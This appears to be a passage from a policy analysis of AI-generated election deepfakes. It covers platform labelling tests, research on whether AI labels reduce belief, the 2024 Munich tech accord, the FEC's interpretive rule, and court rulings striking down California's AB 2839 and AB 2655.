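In October 2025 Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. That month The Washington Post tested eight platforms with one Sora video. It confirmed that the video's Content Credentials were intact before posting it, and all eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

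Two later tests had better results. In March 2026 Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight of the files to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent.

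| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

The tests used different tools and the September samples were tiny, so Instagram's rise from 14 to 82 per cent may be partly an artefact. Some improvement is likely, but the accord may not have caused it. In August 2026 the European Union began requiring AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output, which Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest may have helped.

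A fresh file uploaded with its marks intact is also easy for a platform to label. To see what users come across, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts from the four platforms with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 carried a platform label. Across the whole study, which included another 100 posts found with AI-related search terms, the typical deepfake had 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as a deepfake only when they saw clear signs of fakery, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

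In these tests, about two in three deepfakes on sensitive subjects still reached users without a label, two years after the companies promised to develop this technology. None of the tests measured what the platforms did during 2024, when the accord was in force.

### What a label does to belief

Even perfect labelling would help only if people took notice. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images, some of them labelled. Every kind of label made people believe the posts less, but only slightly. In the first of two experiments, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post.

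Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a much blunter warning. They showed people a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe, then asked whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). In their second experiment, the average answer was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among those who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The warning removed a little over three-fifths of the video's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some treated the video as a clue in a made-up story.

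The same experiment included a real recording of an actor making the confession. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered average belief in his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. This is some of the better evidence for the liar's dividend. It suggests that public campaigns about deepfakes, which the accord encouraged and Accountable Tech ran, can make people doubt genuine footage.

Partial labelling may have a similar drawback. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite earlier findings that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI. If platforms label one deepfake in three, the other two may look more trustworthy than they would with no labels.

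Labels seem to matter even less for written arguments. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which AI-written messages about public policies shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points, whether or not a label disclosed that AI wrote them. The accord did not cover text, and this result suggests that extending its labels to text would have achieved little.

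### The August letter

In August 2024 Accountable Tech and 39 other organisations wrote to the chief executives of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. The accord already covered all five companies, YouTube through its owner, Google. Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Greenpeace USA, the teachers' union AFT, Free Press and four of the partners behind Democracy by Design. The campaign also had a website, No Deepfakes for Democracy.

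The letter, published by Accountable Tech (2024), cited the fake Biden robocalls and an altered video of Kamala Harris that Musk had shared. It made four demands:

- before the US presidential election, put in place systems to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates, election officials and election processes, at federal, state and local level;
- require clear labels on any political AI-generated content, and require creators to disclose which AI tool they used;
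- introduce similar systems for other democracies voting later that year;
- give researchers, journalists and civil society groups insight into how electoral deepfakes spread and how the platform enforces its rules against them.

The first demand exempted harmless entertainment and satire "easily recognized as manipulated media". Moderators would find this exemption as hard to apply as the one for satire in Democracy by Design, because a clip that is obviously a joke on a comedian's account can look like news when a stranger reposts it.

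The letter was much firmer than the accord on removal. The companies had promised to seek to address deceptive content appropriately, which could mean publishing a policy or adding context, while the coalition wanted them to prohibit it by a fixed date. The coalition also asked for data that outsiders could have used to check what the companies said, which went further than the companies' promise to tell the public about their work.

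The labelling demand was broader as well, and the evidence for it is weaker. It applied to all political AI content, even the voice clone of the candidate with laryngitis. It also focused on how people made the content, and in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment an "AI-generated" label reduced belief less than a label warning of manipulation. Naming the tool could help an investigator trace a fake if the person who made the fake told the truth on the form.

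### What the companies delivered

By September, 14 signatories had described their work in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). Some of it was substantial. OpenAI had started adding C2PA records to all images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time, and TikTok had begun reading such records and labeling the files that carried them. Microsoft had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries, including campaign staff and other political participants. Other entries had little to do with elections. LG's research arm described an office assistant for LG employees, which it thought relevant because the assistant cited its sources.

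Three of the five companies that received the letter were among the 14, and their entries show how far they had met its demands. TikTok had widened its ban on fake political endorsements to cover misleading AI content that showed public figures being degraded or harassed. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic synthetic content and labeled election material more prominently. Meta required disclosure for realistic video and audio, and continued to remove only content that broke its general rules. It also reported that it was moving the label for content merely edited with AI into a menu, where fewer people would see it, about two months before the US election. None of the three reported making creators name their AI tool or giving researchers data on how electoral deepfakes spread. Snap and X did not submit entries.

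The main outside assessment of the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It compares what the companies, by then 27, reported to Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, on the accord's website in September, and to the Brennan Center in December. Warner received replies from 85 per cent of them, but only 12 companies answered the Brennan Center. Across the three sets of reports, companies addressed an average of 66 per cent of the eight commitments. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but gave no details of how they worked.

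These figures measure what companies disclosed. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted every company's claims as true and gave the same lowest rating to companies that did nothing and companies that reported nothing. About two-thirds of those lowest ratings resulted from companies never submitting reports. The ratings could therefore miss good work that a company did not report or credit work that it exaggerated. Outsiders could not check, because the accord provided for neither audits nor common measures.

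The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. In February 2025, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* called them "an admirable start" and urged the companies to agree on a longer-term successor, with detailed transparency rules and better data access for researchers. Researchers' access had been getting worse. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, which they used to track how posts spread, and X had raised the price of its data beyond what most of them could pay.

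That month, 25 representatives of technology companies, governments, universities and civil society discussed the accord's future at a roundtable in Munich, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The account mentions no renewal, and the accord does not appear to have been renewed for the 2025 elections or the 2026 American midterms.

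## Binding rules on political deepfakes

By 2024 Accountable Tech no longer expected companies to change by choice. In a fundraising email that year, it told supporters that its work on children's safety had shown that the companies would not make meaningful reforms "unless they're forced to". It was therefore pressing for state and federal laws against deepfakes, including the pornographic kind that had recently targeted Taylor Swift. The email named no bill. What the group wanted for elections is clearer from a comment it sent to a federal regulator in autumn 2023 and a statement a year later defending a California law that a judge had just blocked.

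### The petition to the Federal Election Commission

In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, to make a rule on deepfakes. The first petition failed that June when the six commissioners split 3–3, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). Public Citizen filed a second petition in July. The commission voted unanimously to invite public comment on it and received more than 2,000 responses.

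The petition relied on an existing offence, fraudulent misrepresentation. Sean Cooksey, then the commission's Republican chairman, described its two parts in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. The first bars federal candidates and the people who work for them from pretending to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. The second bars anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party to raise money.

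Past cases show how narrow the first part is. In 2000 the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, sent a letter criticising the Democratic candidate on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the commission found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 it had found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed invented words to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the true source. A candidate can therefore lie about what an opponent said without committing the offence, as long as the message doesn't misrepresent who is speaking.

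Public Citizen wanted the commission to make clear that the offence covered a candidate's deliberately deceptive AI fakes of an opponent, unless the ad conspicuously stated that AI had made the content and that the events were not real. A reasonable argument for this is that a cloned voice is meant to be taken for the opponent's own, much as the letterhead was meant to be taken for the Democrats'. But most campaign ads end by naming the campaign that paid for them, and under the commission's earlier decisions that usually means there was no offence. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that the Republican National Committee applied this reasoning to the DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump hugging Fauci, which it considered lawful as long as the campaign did not claim to be acting for Trump.

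### Accountable Tech's comment

Accountable Tech supported the petition in its comment, *Solicitation for Public Comments Amending Regulation to Include Deliberately Deceptive Artificial Intelligence*. It organised the comment around three of the AI items in Democracy by Design: election hoaxes, deepfakes of public figures and microtargeted ads.

Hardly any of the comment's examples would have fallen under the rule. A fake video of burning ballots is not presented as speaking for a candidate. The fake video of Paul Vallas came from an anonymous account and concerned a city election, while the statute binds candidates for federal office and their agents. The comment also described a candidate for mayor of Toronto who illustrated his campaign promises with AI-generated pictures of homeless camps, but he impersonated no one and was not running for federal office. Microtargeting is a way of delivering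 ads, and how an ad is delivered does not affect whether it is fraudulent misrepresentation.

Accountable Tech also wrote that it supported "extending the Commission's statutory authority", which only Congress can do. Public Citizen was more careful, asking the commission to interpret its existing authority and acknowledging that a rule would not cover outside groups. That is a serious gap, because outside groups pay for a large share of political advertising in the United States. A rule would still have had some value, since federal candidates had begun to use deepfakes, but it would have left most of the dangers in Accountable Tech's comment unaddressed.

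### The commission's refusal

On 19 September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined to make a new rule and instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without adding to it. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the statute as "technology neutral", so the ban applies to AI-assisted media as it does to forged signatures. The vote was 5–1, with the Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

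The guidance confirmed that a campaign may not use AI to impersonate an opponent's campaign, which few people had doubted. It left open the question in the petition, whether a fake recording of the opponent counts as impersonation. The commission said it would decide case by case.

Cooksey's most persuasive reason for refusing was that Congress had written a narrow law. He pointed to pending bills that would give the commission wider powers as evidence that it did not yet have them. He also argued that the commission lacked technical expertise, that campaigns had made little use of AI, and that industry tools such as watermarks were already helping people recognise AI content. Campaigns have since used AI heavily in the 2026 midterms, and platforms have missed many of the watermarks he was counting on. His practical arguments are much weaker now, but the legal argument does not depend on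 how common deepfakes are.

Weintraub accepted that the statute was limited. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her statement, she thought the commission could have acted before the November election if it had moved faster. In her view, it could at least have settled what counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, what effect a disclaimer has, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. Campaigns would have had to ask those questions before running a deepfake, so even a rule that answered only those questions would have been more useful than the guidance.

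Two other Democratic commissioners defended the compromise in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024). They called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped that Congress would do more. They doubted that a rogue actor trying to sway an election would obey a disclaimer requirement the way a campaign would.

The Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule requiring radio and television stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, welcomed the plan as common sense in *New FCC AI Disclosure Rule Is a Desperately Needed Safeguard for Elections*. The rule would not have covered social media, where Accountable Tech expected most of the harm. The agency did not adopt it before the 2024 election, and it had little chance after Brendan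 Carr, who had voted against proposing it, became chairman in January 2025.

### The Harris video and AB 2839

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had put "parody" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video that day with a caption that did not mention parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page on the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

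AB 2839 applied to the people who make and share deepfakes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) sets out its terms. The law banned knowingly and maliciously distributing election material that contained "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates if they were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines if they were likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. It applied for 120 days before any California election and, except for fakes of candidates, for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received such material could sue the distributor for damages. Satire was exempt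 only if it carried a notice in type at least as large as the largest other text on the screen.

Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of California's AB 2839 on 2 October, after it had been in force for 15 days. He wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", as quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*.

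In a statement by Accountable Tech (2024), Gill said that the injunction against AB 2839 (misnumbered in the statement as AB 2389) undermined "sensible public policy". She argued that, with 32 days left before the presidential election, it left bad actors free to use deepfakes against election officials and processes. She exaggerated how much freedom the injunction gave them. Defamation law still applied, as did the federal laws against interfering with voters that in 2023 her own group had urged agencies to use against AI fakes. She also did not respond to the judge's main concern, that the law covered jokes as well.

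### Why the law failed

In August 2025 Mendez made his decision final in the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). By then the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, had joined Kohls. Because AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, the judge applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the means that restrict speech least.

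California passed the first half of the test because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes put elections at risk, citing the Biden robocalls. The state failed the second half because AB 2839 went far beyond the kinds of falsehood that courts already allow states to punish. In a defamation case the person suing must have been harmed, and in a fraud case someone must have relied on the lie. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and let almost any viewer sue. The law was also one-sided, since it banned fakes that made a candidate look foolish but allowed fakes that made the same candidate look heroic.

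The judge also found the wording too vague. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so it would be hard to tell whether it harmed the candidate's prospects. In 2024 the state had argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, but at the 2025 hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video.

Democracy by Design had asked platforms to apply a similar test, but much of what Accountable Tech wanted from companies could not simply be copied into law. A company is free to adopt such a rule and enforce it badly, whereas when a state does so, people can be sued over a joke. Fear of a lawsuit can silence them even if they would have won.

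### Is there time to answer a lie?

Mendez preferred counter-speech, which means answering false claims with true ones. He mentioned fact-checking, public education paid for by the state, and X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. California's expert replied that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment offers some support for this, because a deepfake kept some of its influence even on people who had been warned about it.

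Timing gives the state a better argument. In his 2024 order, Mendez quoted a passage from a 1927 Supreme Court case on answering falsehood with more speech "if there be time" to expose it. There may be no time on the night before a vote, which is when the Vallas video appeared. But this argument supports a ban of days or perhaps a few weeks, and California's started four months before an election. Texas prohibits deepfakes only in the last 30 days.

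The judge suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could punish false statements about when, where and how to vote, punish lies that actually interfere with voters, or allow only harmed candidates to sue. The first two might well cover calls like the Biden robocalls, the clearest case of attempted deception the group's campaign cited. None of these laws would give the state broad power over fakes that merely make a politician look bad.

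### Labels instead of bans

In 2024 Mendez wrote that a narrowly drawn labeling requirement, which restricts speech less than a ban, could be constitutional. A year later he rejected the one in AB 2839. The required notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the rule on type size, but he still rejected the requirement because the law would then have required notices on satire but not on material seriously meant to deceive.

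The state had also asked the judge to assess the label under the less strict test that courts use for campaign finance disclosure, such as a notice of who paid for an ad. He refused, partly because satire is creative work, and added that forcing people to speak would trigger strict scrutiny anyway. Higher courts may be more lenient. The Supreme Court has upheld disclaimers on political ads and has called disclosure a less restrictive alternative to broader regulation, a line Cooksey quoted in his statement against an AI rule.

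A short notice on paid ads from candidates and political committees therefore has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. California's AB 2355, which took effect in 2025, requires such a notice and was not part of Kohls's case. The label on all political AI content that Accountable Tech demanded in its August 2024 letter would be much less likely to survive one if a state imposed it on ordinary users.

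### AB 2655 and the platforms

The second California law, AB 2655, was closer to what the group had asked for in that letter. It required large platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, to remove some of it around elections, and to label other fakes. X and the video site Rumble joined the lawsuit. X had signed the Munich accord nine months before it sued.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason: it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 entirely, including the duty to provide a reporting tool. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protected only X and Rumble, but California then agreed not to enforce the law against any platform. The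 court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among those covered. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the law would make platforms the arbiters of truth in local political races and encourage them to remove lawful posts to be safe. That risk is real, because a platform has much less to fear from such a law if it wrongly deletes a joke than if it leaves up a fake.

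The issues in the brief all concern AB 2655. The ruling against AB 2839 protects only the three named plaintiffs from enforcement by state officials, and a single district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. Someone else who posts an unlabelled parody could in theory still face a private lawsuit, though the ruling would be an obvious defence.

Other states' laws face similar challenges. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, sued over that state's ban on political deepfakes in September 2024, and X sued separately in April 2025. The exact boundaries of Minnesota's law matter even more because it carries criminal penalties. Section 230 is the larger obstacle for Accountable Tech, which saw platforms as the main problem, because a state can address First Amendment objections by narrowing its law, but only Congress can amend Section 230.

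### The position in late 2026

Congress has considered two main bills on AI in campaigns. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit anyone, including outside groups, from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media to influence a federal election. It would close the largest gap in the FEC's powers, but it would face many of the objections that defeated AB 2839. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require notices on political ads made or substantially altered with AI, so it would probably be easier to defend in court. A Senate committee approved both bills in 2024, but neither appears to have become law.

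States have done more. Lindenbaum and Broussard counted more than a dozen states that passed laws on AI in campaign ads in 2024 alone. By the end of 2025, about 28 states had laws on political deepfakes, most of which required disclosure instead of banning the material. The laws' effect on the midterms is hard to see, because most of the AI-made campaign videos the Wesleyan Media Project counted carried no disclosure. Some may have been lawful where they ran, because of gaps between state laws or exemptions for minor uses of AI.

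Other laws apply to AI tools whatever the subject of their output. The European Union's labelling duties, which took effect in August 2026, require AI companies to mark their systems' output and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter duty for obvious satire. California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature set to start the same month, will have a similar effect on large AI providers. From 2027, large platforms there must also show users the origin data in files. These laws come closest to what Gill demanded on the day of the Munich accord. Because they do not depend on subject matter, they should avoid the objection that they single out political speech, though companies could still object to being made to carry labels.

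Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Senators cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reported. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

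Accountable Tech had joined dozens of organisations in urging senators to reject it. In a statement by Accountable Tech (2025), Gill said states had the right and responsibility to lead where Washington had fallen behind. She named algorithmic discrimination and invasive surveillance as the harms at stake and did not mention elections. But Issue One, one of the group's partners in Democracy by Design, warned that the ban would have overturned state laws that protect candidates from deepfakes.

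Gill predicted that the idea would return, and it did within six months. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade judges one law at a time, as Kohls and X had done in California.
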